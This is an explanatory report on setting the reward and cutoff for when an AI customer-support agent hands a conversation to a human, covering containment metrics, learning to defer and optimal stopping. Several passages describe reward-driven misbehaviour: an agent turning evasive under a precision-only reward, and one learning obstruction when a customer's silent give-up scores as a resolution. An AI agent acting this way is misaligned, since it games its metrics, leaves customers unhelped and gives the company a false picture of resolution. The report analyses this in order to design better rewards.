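# Pricing the Handoff to a Human in the Rewards of Customer-Support Agents

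## The handoff decision in automated customer support

An AI customer-support agent is a program built around a large language model. It talks with a customer and works on their problem until it solves the problem, hands the conversation to a human worker, or loses the customer. Earlier support chatbots mostly followed a tree of questions and replies that a developer had written in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers. The model reasons about the conversation so far, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it can reply or needs something from the customer. A tool is ordinary software that the model can operate, such as a program that looks up a delivery or reissues a card. Support agents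 often have five to fifteen tools.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an agent for a referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for bringing in a friend. At each turn, the agent can answer, ask a clarifying question, hand the conversation to a human operator, or send the customer back to general routing because the topic has changed. It hands over when the customer asks for an operator, when the request needs authority the agent lacks or an action it cannot take (its tools only read records), or when a dispute drags on, for instance because the customer rejects the explanation. Difficulty alone is not a reason to hand over if the agent can still answer from its sources.

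A *handoff* is the passing of a conversation to a human worker, which companies also call escalation or transfer. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs that check an agent's behaviour, contains a workable test for handoffs. A reply counts if it transfers the customer to a live person, opens a ticket that a human specialist will handle, tells the customer that a person will be in touch, or links directly to a live chat with a person. A reply that only gives a phone number, an email address or a general support page does not count, because the customer then has to start again alone.

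When a customer asks for a human, the agent has nothing to decide if the company treats the request as binding. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft support bot that allowed only a handoff once a user expressed a wish to talk to a human. In other cases the agent has to judge whether to carry on, and training shapes that judgement.

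### What a reward does

A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did, calculated by a rule that developers write. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same conversation several times, the rule scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developers' intentions affect training only through these scores. If two replies earn the same score, training gives the agent no reason to prefer the better one, and if a bad reply earns more than a good one, training makes the bad reply more common.

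Stoianov and colleagues show the effect by training one model under different rewards. One reward scored only precision, or how well the evidence the agent had looked up supported its factual statements. That agent made fewer unsupported claims, but only 61.8% of its outcomes addressed what the customer needed. The researchers attribute this to evasiveness, since an agent can avoid unsupported statements by replying briefly, answering only part of the question, or deferring to an operator. Another reward scored only coverage, or how much of the verifiable content of a human operator's reply the agent reproduced. That agent addressed what the customer needed 86.8% of the time. However, a second model acting as judge flagged 76.7% of its text answers for unsupported statements or broken rules, against 24.8% for the precision-only agent. In early runs that combined precision and coverage, the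 agent almost stopped consulting its knowledge base, and the team had to add a separate reward for looking things up.

The reward can distort an agent's handoff decisions. If it penalises wrong answers but not handoffs, the agent can protect its score by handing over cases it could have solved. If the handoff penalty is too high, guessing scores better than handing over, even when the guess will probably fail.

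Ideally the reward would score whether the customer's problem was solved. This is feasible on a test bench such as τ-bench, which simulates retail and airline customers. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset paper on evaluating agents, explains that τ-bench's grader compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the state it should have reached, and checks that the agent gave the customer any confirmation the task required. In a live chat nobody has specified the right final state in advance, so companies rely on indirect signs. Microsoft's bot asked users whether its solution had helped and used their answers as its main reward. The engineers also tracked how often users went to a human agent, because those conversations cost the call centre money, but they did not train on that figure.

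### One billing dispute, three endings

An invented case illustrates the difference between the signs and the outcome. Priya finds that her internet provider has charged her $42 twice for March. She opens the chat, and the agent finds two payments on her account, a day apart. The conversation can go three ways.

- **The agent solves it.** The billing record marks the second payment as a duplicate. The agent refunds it, and Priya writes "great, thanks".
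- **The agent hands off.** The record does not settle whether the second payment is a duplicate or a leftover charge from an older plan. The agent passes the conversation to a billing worker, who finds the old plan, cancels it and refunds the money.
- **Priya gives up.** The record is just as unclear, but the agent tells her that the second payment is a temporary hold and will vanish in five days. This is wrong. She objects that the money has already left her account, the agent repeats its explanation in other words, and she closes the window.

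*Resolution* means that the customer's problem is solved, whoever solved it. The *containment rate* is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved. An *assumed resolution* is a conversation that the company counts as resolved because the customer stopped replying or asked for nothing more. A *give-up* is a conversation that the customer leaves with the problem unsolved and without reaching a human, as Priya does in the last version.

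| Ending | Resolution | Contained | Assumed resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds the duplicate | Yes | Yes | No, Priya confirmed it |
| Agent hands off, worker refunds | Yes | No | No |
| Priya gives up | No | Yes | Yes |

The containment rate treats the give-up and the refund the same, and only the handoff, which got Priya her money back, lowers it. Lazzaro (2026), in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, an article for the support-software company Ada, objects that the rate shows whether customers stay in the automated conversation but not whether anyone solved their problems. Stoianov and colleagues, who call the same quantity automation, also caution that closing a conversation does not necessarily mean resolving the problem, and they tracked repeat contact as well. In an eight-day randomised test against an older scripted bot, their agent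 raised the share of conversations closed without an operator from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. This is fair evidence that the extra closures were not mostly give-ups, but it is not conclusive, because customers who give up for good don't make repeat contact either.

Assumed resolution fails on the same ending, though less obviously. The label would have been correct if Priya had received her refund and left without a word, as many satisfied customers do, but a frustrated customer can also leave silently. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for the support agent that the software company Intercom sells, a customer who is unhappy with an answer and just leaves counts as an assumed resolution unless the agent detects the frustration and escalates. If the agent's last message was a clarifying question, Intercom records an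 abandoned conversation and no resolution.

Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a guide to its agent-building product Copilot Studio, has similar categories. When the model plans its own steps, a session that times out is "resolved implied" if no plan is still waiting for the user's input. An engaged session that times out with a plan still waiting, and without an escalation, is "abandoned". Either scheme would therefore probably count Priya's give-up as a resolution, because the agent had finished its explanation and was not waiting for anything from her. Her handoff would count as an escalation, which Microsoft records whether or not the transfer reaches a live person.

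A conversation with a human doesn't guarantee resolution either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 680,676 support chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, most of which human workers handled from start to finish. In 43% of them the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Some may only have wanted an update, but the rate is too high to treat a closed chat as a solved problem.

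### Estimating the chance of success

The agent faced the same unclear billing record when it handed Priya over and when it gave her a wrong explanation. The choice should have depended on *p*, the probability that the agent will resolve the case if it carries on. Any rule for handing off needs a calibrated estimate of *p*.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities of success and actual success rates. Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance of solving each of 100 disputes. If it solves about 80, it is calibrated at that level. If it solves 55, it is overconfident, and 45 customers are left with an unsolved problem where the company expected 20. Calibration alone is not enough to decide which disputes to hand over. An agent that solves three quarters of all disputes and estimates 75% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which disputes it is more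 likely to fail.

Language models are often not even well calibrated. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models a series of yes-or-no predictions drawn from recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and let each model either act on its prediction or escalate to a person. They inferred the accuracy implied by each model's behaviour from how often it escalated when it had no information about its accuracy. The implied accuracy was higher than the real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the two were close on average, at 80% implied and 78% real, but in single conditions the implied figure was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high. These were one-shot predictions, not support conversations, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular support agent.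 Still, a company that relies on an agent's confidence has reason to check it separately on each type of case.

Two bodies of theory address what to do once an estimate is available. One is *selective prediction*, which lets a model decline to answer when its chance of being right is too low. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for declining when declining carries a known penalty, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 described the trade-off between coverage (the share of cases the model answers) and the error rate on those cases. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind in live support. A second model, the critic, scores each consequential step the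 first model proposes, such as sending a message. The software carries out the step if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise gives control to an operator. The system completed 45% of sessions with no operator, including sessions where the customer never replied, and cut operators' active time per customer by 39% with no statistically significant change in the correctness of resolutions.

*Learning to defer* also takes into account the person who would receive the case. It trains a model to choose between answering and passing the case to an expert who can also err. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, aim for a model that adapts to its particular expert, so that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of settling Priya's dispute. If the worker on duty settles nine such disputes in ten, passing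 it on may well be right. If the only person available is a trainee who settles half of them, the agent should keep it, even though its own chance is still 60%.

### The example company's figures

Priya's provider needs numbers for all this. The following are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

- An unresolved or wrongly handled case costs the company $30. This is the *failure cost*, *L*.
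- A handoff costs $6 in labour, waiting and repeated work. This is the *handoff cost*, *c*.
- The human resolves 90% of the cases handed over. This probability is *q*.

The $30 represents costs such as repeat calls, disputed payments and lost goodwill, some of which would come late and be hard to trace. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience with one. Judging by Taobao's rate of repeat contact, the 90% probably overstates how well the human workers do.

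The company also has to choose a fourth number, the *handoff price* λ, which the reward subtracts when the agent hands off. This price need not equal *c*.

Suppose that the reward also subtracts $30 for every case that ends unresolved, including cases that the human fails to resolve, and that λ is zero. Take a dispute that the agent would solve 85% of the time. Carrying on loses $4.50 on average (15% of $30) and handing off loses $3 (10% of $30), so the agent learns to hand off. But the handoff also costs the company $6 that the reward leaves out, so the company spends $9 on a case that would have cost it $4.50. Now set λ at $30 and take a muddled dispute that the agent would solve only 20% of the time. Carrying on loses $24 and handing off loses $33, so the agent learns to keep the customer. This costs the company $24 on average, when a handoff would have cost it $9.

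With λ at $6, the agent makes the cheaper choice in both cases. Handing off is the better action when *p* is below a cutoff, which lies between the two cases and can be calculated from *L*, *c* and *q* with a short formula. This assumes that the reward subtracts $30 when Priya closes the window in frustration. If it scores her silence as a resolution instead, her giving up costs the agent nothing, while a handoff still costs it $6. The reward can then favour obstruction, meaning behaviour that scores well because it stops customers from reaching a human who would have helped them.

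## When handing off is worth its cost

Each of the agent's two options has an expected cost, and the cutoff is the value of *p* at which the costs are equal. If the agent carries on, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and a failure costs *L*, so carrying on costs on average

(1 − *p*)*L*.

If it hands off, the company pays *c* for certain. It also pays *L* whenever the human fails, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, so handing off costs on average

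*c* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

Handing off is the cheaper action when *c* + (1 − *q*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*. Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives the rule: hand off when

*p* < *q* − *c*/*L*.

For Priya's internet provider, with its invented figures, *c*/*L* is 6/30, or 0.20, and the cutoff is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

| Chance that the agent succeeds (*p*) | Cost of carrying on | Cost of handing off | Cheaper action |
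|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $24.00 | $9.00 | Hand off |
| 0.65 | $10.50 | $9.00 | Hand off |
| 0.70 | $9.00 | $9.00 | Either |
| 0.80 | $6.00 | $9.00 | Carry on |
| 0.85 | $4.50 | $9.00 | Carry on |

A handoff pays for itself only if it raises the chance of success by at least *c*/*L*, here 20 percentage points. The agent should therefore keep some cases that a human would be more likely to solve. For example, if the agent would solve 80% of 100 disputes and a human would solve 90%, handing them all over costs $600 and prevents ten failures, which are worth $300.

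If *L* covers only what a failure costs the company, the cutoff ignores the losses of the customers in those ten disputes. It is then right for the company but too low for the company and its customers combined. If each failure also costs the customer $30 in money and time that the company never reimburses, including that loss doubles *L* to $60 and raises the cutoff to 0.80.

The other figures affect the cutoff just as much. If long queues raise *c* to $12, the cutoff drops to 0.50. If instead only trainees are on duty and *q* is 0.60, it drops to 0.40. Once *c* reaches *qL*, which is $27 for the provider, the cutoff is zero and no case is worth handing over.

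The same formula explains the behavior of the two badly trained agents in the previous section. Their reward uses the handoff price λ in place of *c*, so their cutoff is *q* − λ/*L*. When λ is zero, the cutoff is 0.90 and the agent hands over too much. When λ is $30, the cutoff is below zero and the agent hands over nothing.

### Chow's rule: a human who never errs

The oldest version of the cutoff comes from pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs into categories, such as scanned characters into letters, and may reject unclear ones. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for rejecting inputs and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Rejecting an input has a fixed cost and no risk of a later error, which is equivalent here to a human who never errs (*q* = 1). The cutoff then becomes Chow's rule, which is to reject when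 *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule with the cost of a wrong answer set to 1 and the cost of refusing set to *c*. A classifier should refuse when the probability of its most likely answer is at most 1 − *c*. The paper's illustration uses a *c* of 0.2, which is also the provider's ratio of handoff cost to failure cost, so Chow's rule would put the provider's cutoff at 0.80. The correct cutoff is 0.70, lower by the human's 10% failure rate. In a dispute at *p* = 0.75, Chow's rule prices the handoff at $6 and recommends it over carrying on at $7.50. The handoff costs $9 once the human's failures are included, so the company loses an average of $1.50 on each such case.

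Charoenphakdee and colleagues also point out that the rule depends only on whether the probability is above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since the classifier answers either way. They therefore train a set of classifiers to make that judgment without estimating the probability itself. A support agent's estimate of *p* has to be good near 0.70, but estimating 0.3 when the truth is 0.1 doesn't change the decision, because the agent hands the case over in both cases.

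Some companies cannot put a cost on refusing a case. They may instead fix the highest error rate they will accept on the cases the machine answers, or the smallest share of cases it must answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's cost. The machine refuses every case whose risk is above a threshold, answers every case below it, and may have to choose at random for cases exactly at the threshold. A company that sets either target therefore also sets a cutoff and an implicit price for handing off.

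### Learning to defer

The derivation above used a single *q* for every case. Real experts are good at some cases and bad at others, and a model can learn which. In the setting of Mozannar and Sontag, each training example has three parts: the case *x*, the right answer *y*, and the answer *m* that the expert gave. The model consists of a classifier *h*, which answers, and a rejector *r*, which outputs 1 to defer to the expert and 0 to let the classifier answer. The *system loss* is the average, over all cases, of

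(1 − *r*(*x*)) × loss(*h*(*x*), *y*) + *r*(*x*) × loss(*m*, *y*).

Only one of the two terms counts in each case: the classifier's loss if it keeps the case, or the expert's loss if it passes the case on. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the system loss is the share of all cases answered wrongly, whether by the classifier or the expert.

Mozannar and Sontag derive the optimal decisions under this loss. The classifier should give the most probable answer, and the rejector should defer when that answer is no more likely to be right than the expert is on this particular case. This is the cutoff with a free handoff and a *q* that depends on the case. They note that a charge for asking the expert can be added to the expert's loss. The rule is then to defer when *p* < *q*(*x*) − *c*(*x*), with both costs measured in failures.

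The expert may also have information the model lacks. In Priya's dispute, the billing worker can look up the old plan. The rejector has to detect, from the chat and the payment record alone, that this is the kind of case that such information would settle.

#### Why classifier and rejector learn together

A simpler method would train a classifier on all the cases, train another model to predict when the expert is right, and hand a case to the expert when the second model is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which this fails. The data contain two groups, and the expert handles the larger one perfectly. The classifier can only separate the categories with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups, so a classifier trained on all the data fits neither. If the classifier and rejector are trained together, the classifier can ignore the group that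 the expert handles and fit its line to the other.

In 200 artificial problems of this sort, joint training beat the confidence method by 6.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, and it did as well as a model that knew the groups in advance. The advantage depended on a setting that made the classifier ignore cases the expert gets right. With that setting at its ordinary value, joint training only matched the confidence method. Joint training also did better when data was scarce. On an image-recognition task with 2,000 training examples, it reached 70.1% accuracy against the confidence method's 62.3%, partly because it trains one network instead of two.

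The support agent that performs best alone may not be the best partner for a particular support team. For example, if the provider's billing workers settle nearly every disputed payment, training the agent does more good on problems the workers struggle with, such as router faults.

Another of their experiments shows that the combination can be less fair than either of its parts. They paired a classifier that detects offensive posts with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on posts in African-American English and on other posts. They measured how much more often posts in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other posts. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for the pair when the confidence method decided who handled which post. Joint training did not do significantly better on this measure. A support team that checks its agent and its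 workers for equal treatment would also need to check the combination.

#### Why training needs a substitute loss

Nobody trains a model on the system loss directly. Training usually adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss. The system loss counts mistakes, and a small adjustment usually changes no answer and no deferral, so the count stays the same and can't be used to choose the next step.

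Cleverer search doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied about the simplest case, with two possible answers and a classifier and a rejector that each draw one straight boundary. They proved that even when some such pair makes no mistakes together with the expert, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair noticeably better than coin-flipping, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. Without an expert, finding a perfect straight boundary is easy when one exists. With an expert, the classifier's best boundary and the best choice of cases for it to keep depend on each other. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote the problem in a form that commercial optimisation software can solve exactly, but only for data sets of moderate size.

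The usual way out is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that training can lower step by step and whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer, including this one, a share *s*, and the shares add up to 1. The loss on one example is

−log *s*(*y*) − *a* × log *s*(defer),

where *a* is 1 if the expert got this example right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and training pushes the model towards the right answer. When the expert was right, training also pushes it towards deferring, and the two pressures compete.

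At the minimum, the share of each answer is its true probability divided by 1 + *q*(*x*), and the share of "defer" is *q*(*x*) divided by the same number. Suppose that Priya's second payment is a duplicate with probability 0.65, an old plan's charge with probability 0.25 and something else with probability 0.10, and that the billing worker identifies such payments correctly nine times in ten, so *q*(*x*) is 0.90. The three answers then get shares of 0.34, 0.13 and 0.05, and "defer" gets 0.47. "Defer" has the largest share, as it should, because the worker is more likely to be right (0.90) than the most probable answer (0.65).

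Mozannar and Sontag proved that their 2020 surrogate is *consistent*, which means the model that minimises it makes the best possible decision on every case. But the proof assumes that the model can be any function and that the true probabilities are known. A real model comes from a limited family of functions and learns from limited data. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial problem that a pair of straight boundaries solves perfectly, and neither the 2020 surrogate nor any other earlier method they tried found a good pair. They proposed a new surrogate that finds one in such cases, but could not settle whether it is also consistent.

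### Adding a fee for the expert

The guarantees for the surrogates described so far assume that the expert's mistakes are the only cost of deferring, so they don't cover the support agent's $6. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that the surrogate from the 2023 work is consistent under that assumption, a question the earlier work had left open. They also found a related loss whose guarantees hold for any cost of deferring, including an expert's error plus a fixed fee. That loss can still find a perfect pair within a limited family of models when one exists.

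*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains only a router, which picks one of several fixed experts, each with a known fee. A provider can treat the AI agent as an expert with no fee and the human worker as an expert with a $6 fee. A case costs at most $36, when a worker takes it and fails. The loss weights each option by $36 minus what that option cost on the case, so training pushes the router more strongly toward cheaper options.

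The agent's average weight is 36 − 30(1 − *p*), and the worker's is 36 − 9 = 27. Training makes the router's share for each option proportional to its average weight. At *p* = 0.65 the agent's weight is 25.5, less than the worker's 27, so the router hands off. At *p* = 0.75 it is 28.5, so the agent keeps the case. The weights are equal at *p* = 0.70, the cutoff derived earlier.

Their theorem also bounds the added cost of imperfect training. If the surrogate loss is within *u* of its minimum, the average cost per case is within 2√(36*u*) of the best possible. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees an average cost no more than $1.20 per case above the best possible, and an excess of 0.0001 lowers that limit to 12 cents. The actual added cost may be far smaller, but because of the square root, making the limit ten times tighter requires an excess loss one hundred times smaller.

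Training only the router suits companies that build their agent on a language model someone else has trained. In a later paper, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish this *two-stage* setting from the *single-stage* one, in which the predictor and deferral rule are trained together, and give surrogate losses with guarantees for both. Companies that train only the router can leave the language model as it is, but they give up the advantage of an agent that specialises in what its human colleagues find hard.

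*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) tests a forecasting system that can use its own prediction for free or consult outside experts for a fee. With everything else held fixed, the system consulted the experts every time when the fee was zero, 75.3% of the time at a fee of 0.4, 39.9% at 1.6, 13.7% at 3.2 and never at 6.4. At the highest fee, consulting at every step would have given an average loss of 8.898, including the fee, against 4.183 for never consulting. Without the fee, the experts' average loss was about 2.5, so their forecasts were still much better than the system's own, but not by enough to justify a fee of 6.4. The consultation rate fell gradually because the benefit varied from case to case, and on about one forecast in seven it was large enough to justify a fee of 3.2.

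Montreuil and colleagues then let the system buy information for the chosen expert, also for a fee. A piece of information is worth buying exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its price. The system has to choose the expert and the information together, before seeing the information. A support agent can instead ask the customer a question and read the reply before deciding whether to hand off.

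### The value of one more question

Suppose the agent estimates its chance of solving Priya's dispute at *p* = 0.65. Handing off now costs $9, and finishing the case without asking anything more costs $10.50. The agent could also ask whether she recently changed her plan. Say the question costs $0.50 in time and patience, and the answer is equally likely to raise *p* to 0.9 or lower it to 0.4.

If *p* rises to 0.9, the agent carries on, at an expected cost of $3. If it falls to 0.4, carrying on would cost $18, so the agent hands off for $9. The average is $6, and the question brings the total to $6.50. That is $2.50 less than handing off at once, even though 0.65 is below the cutoff.

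The saving comes from matching the action to the reply, so a question that cannot change the action saves nothing. The question doesn't make the agent better at solving the case, because the expected value of *p* after the reply is the average of 0.9 and 0.4, which is still 0.65.

| Possible values of *p* after the reply | Expected cost after the reply | Total with a $0.50 question | Compared with handing off at $9 |
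|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or 0.40 | $6.00 | $6.50 | Saves $2.50 |
| 0.75 or 0.55 | $8.25 | $8.75 | Saves $0.25 |
| 0.69 or 0.61 | $9.00 | $9.50 | Loses $0.50 |

In the last row, both values are below 0.70, so the agent would hand off regardless of Priya's answer and should have done so without asking.

When the agent can ask a useful question, it needs two cutoffs instead of one. Assume that it can ask about the plan in any dispute and that the question is equally informative in each. The figures above imply an encouraging reply in 69% of the cases the agent would go on to solve and in 14% of the others. Asking is then the best action whenever *p* is between about 0.38 and 0.84. Below 0.38, the agent should hand off immediately, because even an encouraging reply would hardly justify continuing. Above 0.84, it should continue without asking. An agent that applies the 0.70 cutoff on every turn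 would hand off many disputes between 0.38 and 0.70 that one question might have settled.

Questions can also drive customers away. If Priya closes the window instead of answering, the case costs $30, and each percentage point of risk that she leaves adds 24 cents to the expected cost. A risk of a little over 10% cancels the whole $2.50. The risk is probably much smaller for the first question in a chat than for the fifth, and a customer who has already explained the problem twice may leave when asked for more details.

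#### Handing off as an optimal stopping problem

In an *optimal stopping* problem, each further observation carries a penalty, and the decision-maker must choose when to stop and act. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats handoff this way, though its handoff is from a small language model to a larger one in the middle of an answer, not from an agent to a person. Shaikh says that "the stopping mathematics is not new" and traces its core to Wald's sequential test of 1945, which keeps collecting evidence until the evidence leaves an interval, much as the agent above keeps asking between 0.38 and 0.84.

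In Shaikh's model the small model works through *T* steps. Each step costs κ and gives a signal that updates the estimated chance of success. At any step the small model can escalate for a fixed cost, after which the larger one succeeds with probability *q*. The simplest rule compares escalating now with finishing the answer. In the symbols used here, it escalates when

*p* < *q* − *c*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*,

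where *T* − *t* is the number of steps left. At the last step this is the familiar cutoff. Earlier the threshold is higher, because finishing also means paying for the remaining steps. If the provider's agent expects a dispute to take six more turns at $0.50 each, the threshold is 0.80.

This rule leaves out the option of deciding later. To include it, the calculation starts at the last step, where the expected cost is the smaller of the cost of handing off and the expected cost of answering. One step earlier, it is the smaller of the cost of handing off and the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of the best decision after the next signal. Repeating this back to the start gives the action with the lowest expected cost for every step and every value of *p*. Shaikh proves that each step always has a threshold for *p* below which the agent should hand off. The worked example with the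 $0.50 question is this calculation with a single step.

The thresholds can be surprisingly low. Shaikh simulated a 40-step task in which the small model succeeds 60% of the time, the larger one succeeds 90% of the time, escalating costs 0.15 of a failure and each step costs 0.002. The simple rule set its first threshold at 0.828, above the small model's success rate of 0.60, and escalated 62% of cases at the first step. The full backward calculation keeps the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rises to 0.75. Waiting costs so little that the small model should escalate early only if it is almost sure to fail. This policy escalated 40% of cases, compared with 68% for the simple rule, and it had a lower cost and higher accuracy (96.0% against 93.4%). However, the simulation was built to match the theory. Shaikh's first trial with real models used one fixed threshold,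 so it did not test the full calculation.

The advice reverses when the per-step penalty κ is high. With κ ten times as high and everything else the same, the best policy is to escalate at once in any of the first 20 steps, almost regardless of *p*, since handing off avoids the penalties for all remaining steps. Support chats could have a low or a high κ, because a turn takes little compute but a customer who is locked out of an account may find every additional turn a burden.

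Other work has applied stopping rules to related problems. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) trains a language model to decide when a salesperson should end a call. Staying on the call longer gives more evidence of whether it will end in a sale, but takes time from the next prospect. The setting is a real conversation, but quitting a sales call ends the matter, whereas a support case continues with someone else. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) studies a permanent switch from a cheap model to another during a task of many steps, to succeed as often as possible within a budget. The switch is triggered by a learned measure of risk that builds up during the task, rather than by a fixed step number.

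### Where support conversations depart from the theory

**The human's chance of success, *q*, varies with the case.** In Shaikh's trial with two coding models, the larger model solved 80.9% of the tasks overall, but only 55.7% of those the smaller one had failed. By the same counts, it solved about 96% of the tasks that the smaller one could do itself. Hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, so *q* is probably lowest where the agent most needs help. In the provider's muddled dispute, which the agent would solve 20% of the time, a handoff saves $15 if *q* is 0.90 and $6 if *q* is 0.60. If *q* is 0.35, the handoff loses $1.50, because the added chance of success is worth less than the $6 it costs.

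Some support cases are hard only for the agent. For example, an agent that can only read records cannot cancel an old plan, but a worker with the right permissions can do it in a minute. Sorting cases by *p* alone can therefore put them in the wrong order for handoff. With the provider's costs, a dispute with *p* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.60 should stay with the agent, but one with *p* = 0.70 and *q* = 0.98 should go to a human. The rule needs the difference between the two probabilities, which learning-to-defer methods estimate when they train on the expert's own record. These methods assume the expert stays the same, but a support line has different people on each shift.

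**The agent can only estimate *p*.** *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best possible when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports that this gave better results on satellite-type sensor images. A support company could likewise set one cutoff for billing and another for technical faults if it finds that the agent is overconfident in one of them. Language models are often overconfident, and training has to account for this.

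*p* is also harder to estimate for a chat than for a category, because the agent's success depends on everything it will do in the rest of the conversation and on whether the customer stays. Shaikh's update treats the signals as independent given the final outcome. But a customer who writes "that's not right" three times in a row may have supplied only one piece of evidence, and an agent that counts all three will become too pessimistic. In a simulation with correlated signals, the policy's advantage over a simple fixed rule shrank but did not vanish.

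**Outcomes arrive late, and only for the option the agent chose.** Learning to defer needs both the expert's answer and the right answer for each training case, and Mozannar and colleagues stress how expensive such data are. A model and a radiologist can both read the same image, but a support case goes to either the agent or a human. Nobody learns whether the agent would have solved Priya's dispute if it hands her over, or what the billing worker would have done if it keeps her.

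Mozannar and Sontag tested a partial remedy for missing expert answers. Human labels were available for only a small part of an image collection, so they trained a second model to predict where people make mistakes and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The resulting system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the confidence method. This worked because the collection had correct labels for every image. Support chats lack correct labels as well as expert answers, at least at first. Even a confirmed refund can fail to arrive, and many of Taobao's customers came back about the same issue in the days after a chat. If the reward is computed when the chat closes, the failure penalty has to be based on a guess, days before anyone can know whether the problem was solved.

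## Measuring what a handoff costs

The cutoff *q* − *c*/*L* depends on three quantities that a company's accounts hardly record. Wages make up only part of *c*, and customers bear the rest, including some who never spoke to the agent. Most of *L* occurs long after the chat has closed, and *q* depends on which cases the agent hands over and how late it hands them over.

The $6 for Priya's internet provider might break down as follows, again with invented amounts. The provider pays an outside call centre 50 cents for each minute worked and values a customer's time at 25 cents a minute.

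| Part of the handoff cost | Time | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker handles the case | 6 minutes | $3.00 | Company |
| Customer waits for the worker | 6 minutes | $1.50 | Customer |
| Customer explains the problem again | 2 minutes | $1.50 | Company $1.00, customer $0.50 |

The company's share is $4. The $6 leaves out the delay a handoff causes for customers further back in line, which can be the largest item on a busy day.

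### Worker time and repeated work

The length of a chat is a poor measure of the work in it, because support workers usually handle several chats at once. Wang and colleagues found that the average chat on Taobao lasted 462 seconds, but the worker attended to it for only 248. At the provider's rate, 462 seconds of labour would cost $3.85 and 248 seconds would cost $2.07.

Only costs that come after the decision belong in *c*. The minutes Priya has already spent with the agent don't count, because they are the same whether or not it hands her over. A company that compares the full length of handed-off chats with the length of chats a human handled from the start is measuring the cost of letting the agent go first, which is a separate decision.

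The agent's earlier work may save the worker some effort. Taobao workers sent about 10 messages when they took over a request the AI agent couldn't handle, compared with 13.8 in the average chat across the whole study. The comparison is rough because the average covers many kinds of problems.

Other work repeats what the customer has already done. In a sample chat from Wang and colleagues, a customer tells the AI agent that she paid 653 and got back only 598, and sends a screenshot. The agent replies that the refund went through correctly. The worker who takes over asks her to wait, then to confirm the order number, and only after that finds the service fee that explains the difference. A company can estimate this cost by having reviewers mark every request for something the customer had already supplied in a sample of transcripts. This is also the part of *c* that the company can most easily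 reduce. If the agent passed on a summary that eliminated the repeated explanation, the provider's *c* would fall to $4.50 and the cutoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.75.

### The customer's wait

Waiting time is easy to log, but customers seem to dislike transfers for reasons beyond the time they take. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) ran online experiments in which people chose between two routes to the same reward. One route had a wait in line followed by service that was certain to succeed. The other offered immediate service that might fail, in which case participants had to wait in line for a second stage. They later sat through three of their choices in real time, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

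One version removed every mention of chatbots and all chance, so both routes were just sequences of waits with known lengths. People who cared only about total time would have picked the two-stage route in about 5.5 of every 11 choices, but participants picked it in about 4.4. They avoided it more when the first stage could fail, and more still when the researchers doubled all the waits and labelled the first stage a chatbot.

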